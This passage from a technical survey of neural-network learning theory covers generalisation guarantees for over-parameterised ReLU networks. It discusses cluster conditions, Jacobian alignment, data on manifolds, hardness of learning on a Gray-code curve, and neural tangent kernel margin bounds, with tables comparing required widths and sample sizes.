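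4. *Training finishes in time.* Each step therefore lowers the loss by a definite amount. The loss starts at a moderate value and can't go below zero, so the error can't stay large for long. In a wide enough network it becomes small before too many units have switched.

The third step depends on the shape of the ReLU. In a network of linear units, errors on different inputs can cancel. On the centred XOR clusters, equal errors at the four corners cancel exactly, so the gradient is zero and training never starts.

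A ReLU unit, however, receives a gradient only from inputs for which it is on. If a badly classified point x lies close to a unit's on/off boundary and no point of another class does, a small change in the unit's starting weights that moves the boundary past x adds or removes x's contribution to the gradient, while the contributions of other classes stay the same. Other points of x's own class can only reinforce this change in the gradient, so the gradient can't be close to zero both when the unit is on for x and when it is off.

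There are enough such units only if points of different classes have clearly different boundaries, which is why the gap δ is needed. The opposite points x and −x share a boundary, even though they are as far apart as two inputs can be. The inequality that Li and Liang use at this point therefore fails when x and −x are in different classes, but adding a constant coordinate to the inputs rules this case out.

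The argument requires all the points in a cluster to cross a unit's boundary at nearly the same time. With more clusters, fewer units have a boundary near one cluster and far from all the clusters of other classes, unless "near" is defined more narrowly. The limit on cluster diameter therefore shrinks as l grows.

Every batch in this proof consists of new examples, so its gradient estimates the gradient on the whole distribution. The proof therefore follows the expected loss on new data directly, without the separate step from training error to test error used in the compression argument of Brutzkus and colleagues.

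### Cutting a class into smaller pieces does not help

Li and Liang suggest that a complicated class can be divided into more clusters, and that the condition will hold as long as the diameters shrink faster than the number of clusters grows. This never helps when the class forms one connected piece. If a curve of length ℓ is cut into l equal pieces, each piece has length ℓ/l, which must be at most δ/(8l). The l cancels, so the requirement is ℓ ≤ δ/8 for any number of pieces.

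Splitting a connected class, such as a bent curve, into several clusters does not make the condition easier to meet. If l clusters cover the class, a chain of at most l touching clusters links any two of its points. Each cluster is at most δ/(8l) across, so the whole class is at most l · δ/(8l) = δ/8 across and already meets the condition as a single cluster.

Cutting a surface into smaller clusters makes the condition harder to meet. Dividing a square into q rows and q columns reduces the diameter of the tiles by a factor of q, but it reduces the permitted diameter by a factor of q². The table shows both cases for a gap of δ = 1, ignoring the slight curvature that inputs of length 1 would have.

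| Number of pieces | Permitted diameter | Piece of a curve of length 0.5 | Tile of a square with side 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 (4 times too large) | 0.71 (6 times too large) |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.125 (4 times) | 0.35 (11 times) |
| 16 | 0.0078 | 0.031 (4 times) | 0.18 (23 times) |
| 100 | 0.00125 | 0.005 (4 times) | 0.071 (57 times) |

Allowing several clusters per class therefore helps only if the class has gaps in it, as each XOR class does. Li and Liang state without proof that any number above 1 can replace the 8 in the condition, given more examples. Even then, a connected class would have to be narrower than its distance from the other classes. Two classes shaped like parallel arcs of length 1 that are 0.5 apart would fail the condition, although a hyperplane separates them easily. So the cluster condition and linear separability each cover data that the other excludes.

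Li and Liang name data that are separable under some other distance, such as distance along a curved surface, as an important open problem.

### Experiments on artificial clusters and MNIST

The proof makes three predictions that can be tested at ordinary widths. The on/off states should mostly stay the same, the weights should change little relative to their initial size, and the accumulated changes should lie mainly in a few directions. Li and Liang tested all three on artificial data with 1,000 coordinates and ten classes of two Gaussian clusters each. They used 1,000 training examples and ran SGD for 400 steps with batches of 16.

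Test accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, and sooner in wider networks. Fewer than a tenth of the on/off states differed from their initial values, and the change in the weights was less than a tenth of their initial norm. The matrix of accumulated weight changes had 20 singular values much larger than the rest, equal to the number of clusters. On MNIST, after 20,000 steps with batches of 64, the results were similar but less pronounced.

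Li and Liang also measured how many training steps networks of different widths took to reach 98 per cent accuracy on the artificial data and 95 per cent on MNIST. The number was roughly the same at every width, as the proof predicts. By that point, the weights of a network with m hidden units had moved by about 0.67/√m of their starting length on the artificial data and 8/√m on MNIST, or 0.7 and 8 per cent for 10,000 hidden units. They leave the explanation for later work, but one would expect a rate of 1/√m from a learning rate proportional to 1/m and starting weights of size 1/√m.

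These results support the account of the training process better than they support the cluster condition. The artificial data do not meet the condition, because two points from the same cluster are typically about 0.2 times as far apart as two points from different clusters, above the limit of 0.0625. The network still learned the data perfectly, so the condition is far from necessary here.

The data also do not test whether SGD can learn classes that no hyperplane separates. Twenty random centres in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so a hyperplane can separate them under any labelling, and the clusters are tight enough for it to separate the examples too. When Li and Liang widened the clusters, or increased their number to as many as seven per class, test accuracy fell and training took longer. With seven per class, each cluster had only about 14 training examples.

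### Deep networks, and why separated inputs are not enough

*Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) extended this kind of argument to two-class problems and networks with any number L of hidden layers. Cao and Gu use ordinary gradient descent, which returns to the same examples at every step, so they must separately bound the gap between training and test error. They do this with a uniform convergence bound that covers only networks whose weights are within a small distance τ of the starting weights. The main term of the bound is of order Lτ√(m/n).

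The remaining task is to show that gradient descent reaches a low training error without leaving this neighbourhood. Cao and Gu prove that it does if the gradient is never too small, meaning at least B√m times a smoothed version of the training error, for some number B. The distance τ is then about 1/(Bε√m), so the width cancels, and for very wide networks the test error is at most of the order of

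ε + L²/(Bε√n).

Whether the bound is useful now depends on B. Earlier work had shown that B is positive whenever the training inputs are all at least some fixed distance apart, but that value of B shrinks so fast as n grows that the bound does not improve with more data. Cao and Gu explain that this is unavoidable because the distances between individual inputs give no information about the labels, which might be random. Li and Liang's gap avoids this problem because it is between classes, so it relates the labels to the inputs.

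Cao and Gu's own condition makes the connection in a different way. Consider all functions of the form

f(x) = average over random u of c(u)·σ(u·x),

where u has independent standard normal coordinates, σ is the ReLU and c(u) is always between −1 and 1. Such a function is an infinitely wide two-layer network with random hidden weights. The condition is that one of these functions satisfies y·f(x) ≥ γ for every example, for some γ above zero.

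Linear separability is a special case of this condition. If w* is a separating vector, setting c(u) to the sign of u·w* gives a linear function, with γ about 0.4 times the linear margin. The condition also covers the XOR clusters. For the centred square, with each point scaled to length 1, setting c(u) to the sign of u₁u₂ separates the classes with γ of about 0.165.

Under this condition, the required number of examples is of order L⁴4^L/(γ²ε⁴), and the width must grow like 1/ε¹⁴. The dependence on ε is much weaker than in Li and Liang's proof, but going from one hidden layer to five multiplies the number of examples by 160,000. A second condition, which instead uses the random features of a deep network's last hidden layer, removes the factor 4^L but keeps L⁴. Under both conditions, random features already separate the classes before training, and extra layers only make the bound worse.

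### How well the labels fit the network's dominant directions

The cluster condition either holds or fails. Oymak and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure of the Jacobian*, replaced it with a quantity that one can measure on any data set. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training examples with respect to its weights. It has one row for each output on each example and one column for each weight. Let r be the list of differences between outputs and labels. With the squared loss, and as long as the Jacobian barely changes, one step of gradient descent turns r into

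r − ηJJᵀr.

The singular value decomposition splits r into perpendicular directions, each with its own singular value λ. Each step multiplies the component of r along a direction by 1 − ηλ². If the error along the direction with the largest singular value halves at every step, the error along a direction with a tenth of that singular value takes 138 steps to halve.

Oymak and colleagues call the span of the directions with large singular values the information space, and the span of the rest the nuisance space. Their theorem covers two-layer networks with a smooth activation, trained for a limited number of steps. The bound on the test error has two main parts. One is twice the share of the label vector's length that lies in the nuisance space, and the other depends on how far the weights must move to fit the labels. If the cut-off between large and small singular values is fixed relative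 to the size of the data, the required width grows only like log n.

Clustered data are the ideal case. Suppose each cluster is a single point, repeated many times in the training set. The Jacobian then has rank at most k²l, the number of outputs times the number of distinct inputs, no matter how large the training set is. Labels that are the same throughout each cluster lie entirely in the information space, whereas random labels do not. With one output, four XOR points and 1,000 training examples, coin-toss labels have on average only 0.4 per cent of their squared length in this four-dimensional space.

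For Gaussian clusters, Oymak and colleagues derive a test error of order √(k²l/(nλ)), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix for the cluster centres. With the ReLU kernel, λ is about 0.23 for the lifted XOR centres. Its eigenvector is the XOR labelling, so the network learns XOR more slowly than any other labelling of the four corners.

The next table compares the guarantees for XOR and a target error of 10 per cent, leaving out constants and logarithms.

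| Condition on the data | Hidden units per layer | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters at most δ/(8l) across | 3 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| Random-feature margin, one hidden layer | 5 × 10²² | 1.5 million |
| Random-feature margin, five hidden layers | 10⁴⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Very tight Gaussian clusters | 1.4 million | 3,400 |

The last row applies only if the spread of each cluster is at most of the order of k/n, which is 0.0006 for 3,400 examples. This makes it less practical than it looks, since the lifted XOR clusters have a radius of 0.029, about 50 times as much. The limit also shrinks as the training set grows, so the theorem can stop applying to a problem when examples are added.

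Oymak and colleagues measured the alignment on real images. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet20, on 9,999 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, aeroplanes and birds, and took the top 50 of about 30,000 directions as the information space. The table gives the share of the label vector's length that lies in this space.

| Training labels | Jacobian before training | Jacobian after training |
|---|---|---|
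| All correct | 0.724 | 0.987 |
| Half of them wrong | 0.587 | 0.751 |

The figure of 0.587 is less impressive than it looks. Each label consists of a single 1 and two 0s, so the part of the label vector that is the same for all examples accounts for 0.577 of its length under any balanced labelling. If the information space contains this part, then before training it contains almost nothing else of the corrupted labels, but clearly more of the correct ones.

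The theorem still gives no useful bound for ResNet20, even if we ignore that the theorem is about two-layer networks. With correct labels, the share in the nuisance space is 0.690 before training, so the first part of the bound alone is 138 per cent. With the Jacobian from the end of training, it would be 32 per cent. The rise in alignment from 0.724 to 0.987 is evidence that training changes the network's features to suit the labels. None of the proofs in this section describe this change, which Oymak and colleagues observed but did not prove.

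The split into fast and slow directions also explains why stopping early helps when some labels are wrong. With half the labels wrong, the test error was lowest after about 100 epochs and then rose steadily because of the nuisance space, while the test error in the information space stayed stable. In a tight cluster, the fast directions can fit only the average label, which is closest to the correct class as long as correct labels are the most common there. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, for structured data with a constant fraction of wrong labels. In the first few steps, gradient descent fits the correct labels, and the wrong ones have essentially no effect. Fitting the wrong labels as well requires moving the weights far from their starting point, which takes many more steps.

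## Data on low-dimensional curves and surfaces

A manifold is a set of points that looks like flat space up close. A smooth curve looks like a line, and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. The intrinsic dimension d of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, while the ambient dimension D is the number of coordinates in each input. For example, rotating a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten 4 through a full circle produces a closed curve of pictures in a space with D = 784. The angle alone identifies each picture, so d = 1. Allowing horizontal and vertical shifts as well raises d to 3.

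The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that high-dimensional data lie on or near a low-dimensional curve or surface. It differs from the cluster condition of Li and Liang, under which a connected class can be no wider than an eighth of its distance from the other classes. The curve of rotated 4s may be far longer than its distance from the curve of rotated 1s, and may wind around that curve. Conversely, a tight cluster may spread in all D directions.

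### Two curves on a sphere

Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020), in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, studied when gradient descent on a deep ReLU network learns to separate two manifolds on the unit sphere. They analysed the one-dimensional case, in which each class is a smooth curve and the curves do not cross. Training uses the squared loss and small steps from random starting weights. With high probability, the trained network classifies every point on both curves correctly, so its test error is zero for every distribution on the curves.

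This theorem depends on a mathematical object called a certificate, which Buchanan and colleagues constructed only for two circles around a common axis, like two circles of latitude on a globe. If Δ is the smallest angle between the circles, a depth of order 1/Δ is enough. But a plane separates two such circles, so a linear classifier with a threshold could also tell them apart. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results on the tangent kernel of a shallow network cover this case.

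Wang, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves*, proved that a certificate exists for a much wider range of closed curves, including pairs that no hyperplane separates. No two points may be more than 90 degrees apart, which always holds for images with non-negative pixel values. The required depth L depends mainly on three properties:

- *Curvature κ.* This is the most that either curve bends away from a great circle of the sphere.
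- *Separation Δ.* This is now the smallest angle between two points that lie on different curves or far apart along the same curve. A handwritten 1 looks almost the same after half a turn, so its curve of rotations nearly meets itself.
- *Number of returns.* This counts how often a curve loops back close to the same point.

The depth must exceed the largest of several terms. One is a power of 1/Δ whose exponent grows with the number of returns, and another is a polynomial in 1/Δ of degree up to 24. A third grows exponentially with the curvature times the total length of the curves, so doubling the length at the same curvature squares this term. The required depth depends on the ambient dimension only through logarithms, but one of them is raised to the 24th power. For a dimension of 1,000, (ln 1,000)²⁴ is about 10²⁰.

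For a network of depth L, the width must be of order L⁹⁹, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the number of training examples must be at least L¹⁰. Even a depth of 10 would require about 10⁹⁹ units per layer and ten billion examples. For the two circles, once 1/Δ determines the depth, halving the gap Δ doubles the depth and multiplies the number of examples by about 1,000 and the width by about 6 × 10²⁹.

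Buchanan and colleagues attribute the excessive width to their proof, which treats every change in the kernel during training as harmful. A width proportional to the depth is enough to make the kernel at the start of training nearly independent of the random weights. The required width does not depend on the number of examples.

### Why depth sharpens the kernel

In both proofs the weights barely move, so the tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) describes training. It measures how much a step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. For a wide ReLU network with m units per layer, Wang and colleagues approximate it by

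Θ = (m/2) · (P₀ + P₁ + … + P_(L−1)), with P_ℓ = (1 − ν_ℓ/π)(1 − ν_(ℓ+1)/π) … (1 − ν_(L−1)/π).

Here ν₀ is the angle between the two inputs, and ν_ℓ is approximately the angle between their hidden representations after ℓ layers. Each layer shrinks a small angle ν to about ν − ν²/(3π).

For identical inputs, every angle is zero and the sum equals L. For two different inputs, the angle after ℓ layers is close to 3π/ℓ when ℓ is large, whatever its initial value, and the sum levels off at about L/4. A deep network's kernel is therefore a peak on an almost flat plateau. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting the constant part does not affect the argument. For large L, the remaining peak falls to half its height at an angle of roughly 240/L degrees, which is a little over 2 degrees for 100 layers and about a quarter of a degree for 1,000.

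If the peak is wider than the gap between the curves, a correction at a point on one curve pushes the outputs at nearby points on the other curve in the same direction, even though the two curves have opposite labels. If the peak is much narrower than the gap, each correction affects mainly its own curve. Since the width of the peak is proportional to 1/L, this also explains why the two circles require L ≥ C/Δ.

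The rest of the proof can then treat the curves almost separately. A short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the kernel acts in nearly the same way everywhere along it. Fourier analysis shows that gradient descent quickly removes errors that vary slowly along a curve. The labels are constant on each curve, and a sufficiently wide, deep network starts with almost constant outputs, so the initial error varies slowly.

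The certificate makes this precise without a formula for the kernel's eigenfunctions, which nobody has for general curves. It is a function g that the kernel maps approximately to the initial error. The error's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ is then about λ times that of g. If g is small, little of the error lies in directions with small eigenvalues, where gradient descent is slow. Wang and colleagues computed certificates numerically for one pair of curves. The certificates were largest near where the curves are closest and shrank as depth increased.

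More depth is not always better, because a kernel with a narrow peak requires closely spaced training examples. Wang and colleagues cite an infinite-depth limit in which the kernel becomes a spike and the network cannot generalise at all. They also point out that the theorem requires a very deep network even when a hyperplane separates two winding curves, a case in which gradient descent should succeed without great depth. It is an open question whether any pair of curves needs a deep tangent kernel.

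### Error rates set by intrinsic dimension

A separate line of work asks how many examples are needed to estimate a smooth function on a manifold, whatever the cost of computation. Let β measure smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the function has. Schmidt-Hieber, in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (2019), obtained a mean squared error of order

n^(−2β/(2β + d)),

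as *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) summarises the result. Without the manifold assumption, D takes the place of d in the standard rate. The table uses β = 2 and leaves out constants.

| Dimension in the formula | Error shrinks like | Increase in examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.8) | 2.4 times |
| 2 | n^(−0.67) | 2.8 times |
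| 20 | n^(−0.17) | 64 times |
| 784 | n^(−0.005) | 2 × 10⁵⁹ times |

Nakada and Imaizumi proved the same rate with the Minkowski dimension in place of d. It measures how fast the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink, so it also applies to sets that are not smooth. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) studies data that lie only near a manifold. *Learning Beyond Euclid* (2025) gives a generalisation bound that depends on the intrinsic dimension, with a penalty for negative curvature. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) considers functions built from simpler ones on sets of low intrinsic dimension.

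The regression rates apply to the best-fitting network in a class of suitable size, and they do not show that gradient descent finds it. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) similarly notes that, for hierarchical tasks, a network may represent a function efficiently and still be unable to learn it by gradient descent. It also notes that ordinary kernel methods can exploit low intrinsic dimension, and concludes that the manifold hypothesis alone does not fully explain the efficiency of deep learning. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) extends work on training to diffusion models, which generate new data instead of labelling them.

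### A curve on which learning is hard

Low dimension and limited curvature do not guarantee that a network can be trained efficiently. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) proved this in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* with a curve that passes near every corner of a high-dimensional cube. The curve follows the order of a Gray code, a list of all strings of k bits in which neighbours differ in one bit, and rounds off each turn with a quarter circle. For three bits, the list is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

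Kiani and colleagues limit how sharply the curve bends by setting a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance R such that every point closer than R to the curve has a single nearest point on it. A large reach rules out both sharp bends and near self-intersections. With R = 0.5, a 100-dimensional cube has room for a curve that passes 2¹⁰⁰ corners and is about 10³⁰ long. For a larger reach, they repeat each of a corner's 100 bits about 4R² times, so a reach of 5 takes 10,000 coordinates.

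The function to be learned is the parity of an unknown subset of the first half of the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in the subset are 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of width proportional to the number of bits can compute it. In the Gray code, the later bits change far more often than the earlier ones, so at a random point on the curve, the first half of the bits are almost always exactly 0 or 1, and all their combinations are almost equally likely. Learning on this one-dimensional curve is therefore as hard as learning an unknown parity from random bit strings.

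The first lower bound concerns statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm sees no individual examples. It asks for averages over the distribution, and each answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients fits this description, because a gradient is an average over the data. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two random points on the curve. Their bit strings almost always differ, and if the subset is chosen at random, their labels are then independent coin tosses.
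2. The correct answer to any query is therefore nearly the same for almost all subsets.
3. If the algorithm always receives the average answer, each query rules out only a tiny share of the possible subsets.

For 200 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, the argument gives a lower bound on the order of 10²⁴ queries. This is consistent with the guarantee in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, which covers the parity of all inputs, so the learner does not have to find out which bits count.

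Kiani and colleagues also trained networks on such a curve with R = 0.5, using new examples at every step. A network with one hidden layer, whose width was twice the number of coordinates, learned random parities when there were few coordinates but not when there were many. A network with three hidden layers also failed when there were many coordinates.

### The assumptions behind the lower bounds

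The statistical-query bound relies on no unproved assumption, but it does not cover some algorithms, including Gaussian elimination. Each correctly labelled bit string gives a linear equation modulo 2 for the unknown subset, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly, given slightly more examples than bits.

A second bound covers all polynomial-time algorithms, but it depends on a conjecture about Goldreich's pseudorandom generator. This generator stretches N random bits into a longer string, computing each output bit by applying a fixed rule to k randomly chosen input bits. The conjecture is that for every s > 1, some constant k and some rule produce Nˢ bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random ones with an advantage above one third. If the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all networks with one hidden layer on this curve to a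 small error, even when their width is a small power of D.

Known attacks do not refute the conjecture. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) lists attacks on such generators that take subexponential time, which can be far longer than polynomial time. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) gives a polynomial-time attack on the generator with a prominent rule, XOR-MAJ, but for particular patterns of connections between input and output bits. Kiani and colleagues assume random connections and need only one secure rule. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) still treats the generator as an influential candidate and bases a new conjecture on it.

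Neither bound assumes the exponential time hypothesis, so its refutation in October 2026 does not affect them. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms, takes exponential time. The algorithm that refuted it does apply to Goldreich's generator, because recovering the input bits is a k-SAT problem. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as 2^(O(N log log N/√log N)), apart from a polynomial factor, which is far from polynomial. The conjecture therefore still stands, although it is unproved, and a proof would also settle P versus NP.

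### Volume and curvature conditions that restore learnability

The hard curve has only one dimension, but it is so long that no feasible training set comes close to most of it. Kiani and colleagues show that learning is possible in polynomial time if a polynomial number of training examples is enough for almost every new point on the manifold to lie within a small distance ε of one of them. The network that produced the labels must also have a fixed depth, and its width and weights may grow only polynomially with D. Moving the input then changes the output by at most the distance moved times a factor polynomial in D. The learner can therefore give each new point the label of a nearby training example, and the error is low if ε is small enough. This method does not train a network, so the result does not guarantee that gradient descent succeeds.

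Some conditions on curvature and volume ensure such coverage. One is a positive lower bound on the Ricci curvature, which measures how the growth of small balls in the manifold differs from that in flat space. A positive bound forces the manifold to close up, as a sphere does, and limits its size. Negative curvature is allowed if the manifold's radius grows no faster than log D. The manifold may also have several separate pieces, if their number is at most polynomial in D.

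A large enough reach has the same effect. The cube's diagonal has length √D, so a manifold whose reach grows faster than √D has little room to turn back on itself, and its volume is at most polynomial in D. The hard curves exist whenever the reach grows like D^α with α < 1/2. Kiani and colleagues leave open the case where the reach grows like √D.

The two-curve theorem is consistent with this boundary, because the depth it requires is exponential in length times curvature, which would make it useless for a curve of length 10³⁰.

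Covering the manifold with training examples is sufficient for generalisation but far from necessary. In another experiment, Kiani and colleagues placed the inputs on a unit sphere in a random ten-dimensional subspace and labelled them with networks that are hard to learn when the inputs are Gaussian in all D dimensions. A network with 100 hidden units reached a low test error from 1,000 examples at every ambient dimension they tried, even though covering that sphere with balls of radius 0.1 would take several billion balls.

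## Separability in the features of the network's tangent kernel

In the proofs for clusters and for curves, the weights of a very wide network barely change. Training it is therefore close to training a linear classifier on features that the random starting weights determine. A more general condition is that a hyperplane separates the classes in those features with a margin γ.

### From the network to a linear model

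Take a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x)) / √m.

Each output weight a is a random +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The hidden weights start as independent standard normal numbers, and all inputs have length 1. Now change the weights of each unit s from w_s to w_s + v_s. A unit that is off for x and stays off contributes nothing, before or after. A unit that is on and stays on adds a_s(v_s·x)/√m to the output. As long as no unit switches, the new output is exactly

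starting output + (sum of a_s(v_s·x) over the units that are on for x) / √m.

This is a linear function of the changes v. Its features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, with one block per unit. A unit's block is a_s·x/√m if the unit is on for x at the start, and all zeros if it is off. The same method works for deeper networks, but the linear formula is then only an approximation.

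The tangent kernel is the product of two inputs' feature lists. Here it equals x·x′ times the share of units that are on for both inputs. In a very wide network this share depends only on the angle ν between them, so the kernel is

k(x, x′) = cos ν · (π − ν) / (2π).

It is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.17 for inputs 60 degrees apart and zero for perpendicular ones.

Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, define the margin in the limit of infinite width. A separator assigns to every possible starting weight vector w a direction v(w) of length at most 1, in which a unit starting at w should move. The NTK margin is at least γ if some separator satisfies

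y · (average over random w of v(w)·x, counting only units with w·x > 0) ≥ γ

for almost every example (x, y). Since a unit is on for half of all w, γ cannot exceed one half. The limit on the length of v(w) means that no single unit has to move far. Li, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, use a version for finite networks with L hidden layers. Some direction of length 1 in the space of all the weights must have a product of at least γ with y times the feature list of every training example.

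### Which data have a wide margin

If a unit vector u separates the classes in input space with margin γ₀, we can set v(w) = u for every unit. Half the units are active for any input, so the NTK margin is at least γ₀/2. Every distribution that is linearly separable with a margin therefore meets the condition.

The XOR clusters, which no hyperplane separates, also satisfy the condition. Their centres are the four corners of the centred square, with a constant coordinate added and the length scaled to 1. If each unit moves along the sum of y·x over the corners for which it is on, the centres have a margin of about 0.21. Moving an input by a small distance r switches a fraction of about r/π of the units on or off, and changes the contribution of each unit that stays on by at most r. Since half of the units are on, the margin falls by at most about 0.82r. The clusters have a radius of 0.029 after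 scaling, so their margin is still at least 0.19. By the same reasoning, other clustered data is separable if the cluster centres have a margin γ and the clusters have a radius clearly below γ/0.82.

In Ji and Telgarsky's own example, each input has d coordinates, and the label depends only on the first two, in an XOR pattern. In the positive class, the first coordinate is ±1/√(d − 1) and the second is zero. In the negative class, the first is zero and the second is ±1/√(d − 1). The remaining d − 2 coordinates are each ±1/√(d − 1), with random signs. Their separator moves each unit in a direction that depends only on the unit's first two starting weights. If the first weight is larger in absolute value, the unit moves along the first axis, in the direction of that weight's sign. Otherwise it moves along the second axis, in the direction opposite to the second weight's sign.

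They prove that the margin is at least 1/(60d). One factor of 1/√d comes from the size of the coordinate that carries the signal. The other arises because the noise coordinates largely determine whether a unit is on, so the contributions of units that move in opposite directions almost cancel, and the signal leaves an imbalance of order 1/√d. Calculating this imbalance for large d gives a margin of about 0.23/d for this separator, so the bound has the right order in d but a conservative constant.

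### Ji and Telgarsky's theorem

Ji and Telgarsky train the hidden layer with gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. For a target loss ε and a failure probability δ, let

λ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / γ.

If the network has at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ hidden units and the step size η is at most 1, the average training loss over the first 2λ²/(ηε) steps is at most ε. The proof has four parts:

1. *The finite network inherits the margin.* Give each unit s the direction a_s·v(w_s)/√m. Together these form one direction U in weight space, of length at most 1. Its product with y times an example's features is an average of m independent terms between −1 and 1, with an expected value of at least γ. With high probability it is therefore close to γ or above on all n training examples.
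2. *A good solution lies nearby.* The starting outputs are no larger than √(2 ln(4n/δ)). Moving a distance λ along U adds about λγ to y·f(x), which is enough to bring the loss below ε/4.
3. *Training approaches that solution.* At each step, η times the current loss is at most the drop in squared distance to the nearby solution, plus 2η times that solution's loss under the current features. The squared distance starts at λ² or less and cannot become negative, which limits the sum of the losses.
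4. *No unit moves far.* As in the perceptron proof, every step increases the overlap with U, and the overlap cannot exceed the order of λ. This limits each unit's total movement to 4λ/(γ√m). At the required width that is at most γ²/16, so few units switch and the features in the third part stay almost unchanged.

Earlier proofs of this kind bounded the movement by a quantity that grew with the number of steps. The number of steps is proportional to 1/ε, so the required width grew like a power of 1/ε. Cao and Gu's width, for example, grows like 1/ε¹⁴. In Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, the width depends on n, 1/ε and 1/δ only through logarithms, hence "polylogarithmic" in their title. It depends on the margin as 1/γ⁸, because λ contains 1/γ.

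For a margin of γ = 0.1, ε = δ = 0.01 and a million training examples, the formula requires about 10¹⁵ hidden units. Multiplying the number of examples by a million would raise the required width by a third, while halving the margin would multiply it by 256.

Since every unit stays close to its starting weights, a uniform convergence bound over that small neighbourhood gives the test error. For the network at the step with the lowest training loss, it is at most

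2ε + 16(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε)) / (γ²√n),

plus a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n). In the example with a million training examples this is far above 100 per cent, and with 10¹² it is 4.3 per cent. For SGD that uses each example once, Ji and Telgarsky prove a better sample complexity, of order 1/(γ²ε). On the noisy XOR data this comes to order d²/ε, and an earlier lower bound shows that tangent-kernel classifiers need on the order of d² examples.

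In this approach, the width must depend to some extent on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky take four noisy XOR inputs that share their irrelevant coordinates. If d is at least 20 and the network has at most √(d − 2)/4 hidden units, then with probability one half no hyperplane separates the four inputs in the starting features. But this only shows that the width must grow at least as fast as 1/√γ, which is far smaller than 1/γ⁸. They also note that gradient descent may still solve the problem with fewer units by changing the network's features.

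### How the rates improved

Later work improved the dependence on n and extended the result to deep networks. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) kept the width polylogarithmic in n and 1/ε for any depth. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2024) improved the rate from 1/√n to 1/n for one hidden layer, but only for smooth activations and on average over training sets. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved the same rate for the ReLU, with high probability. For deep networks, Hossein Taheri and two co-authors obtained a rate of 1/n with smooth activations in 2025, and Li and colleagues then did so with the ReLU.

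The table follows Li and colleagues' comparison, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bounds of order 1/n are on the expected cross-entropy loss, which also limits the test error. The widths in the last column are for γ = 0.1, with five hidden layers in the deep cases.

| Result | Network | Bound | Required width | Width for γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | ReLU, one hidden layer | 1/(γ²√n) | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
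| Lei and colleagues | ReLU, one hidden layer | 1/(γ²n) | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU, L hidden layers | e^(O(L))·√(m/n)/γ | L²²/γ⁸ | 2 × 10²³ |
| Hossein Taheri and co-authors | smooth, L hidden layers | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) | 1/γ^(6L+4) | 10³⁴ |
| Li and colleagues | ReLU, L hidden layers | L⁶/(γ²n) | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |

Lei and colleagues improved the rate from 1/√n to 1/n by using the fact that a network whose training loss is nearly zero has a smaller gap between training and test loss than the general bound allows. This gives 1/(γ⁴n). To reduce γ⁴ to γ², they split the units for each example into two groups. A few units start so close to their on/off boundary that they might switch, and for these a crude estimate is enough. The others behave as linear functions, which allow much sharper estimates.

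For deep networks, the obstacle was a factor that grows exponentially with the depth L, because the usual proofs multiply one bound per layer, each a constant above 1. Li and colleagues instead control the network's outputs on a fine grid of inputs and then extend the result to the inputs in between. The grid contains exponentially many points, but the width only has to grow with the logarithm of that number. With this method, the outputs near the starting weights change at a rate of at most order L², instead of a rate exponential in L. The logarithm also introduces a factor of d, omitted from the table, into the width that the full theorem requires.

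The remaining powers of L are still expensive. The next table uses their formulas for γ = 0.1, again without constants and logarithms.

| Hidden layers L | Units per layer, L¹⁶/γ⁸ | Examples for a bound of 0.1, L⁶/(0.1γ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6.6 × 10¹² | 64,000 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 16 million |
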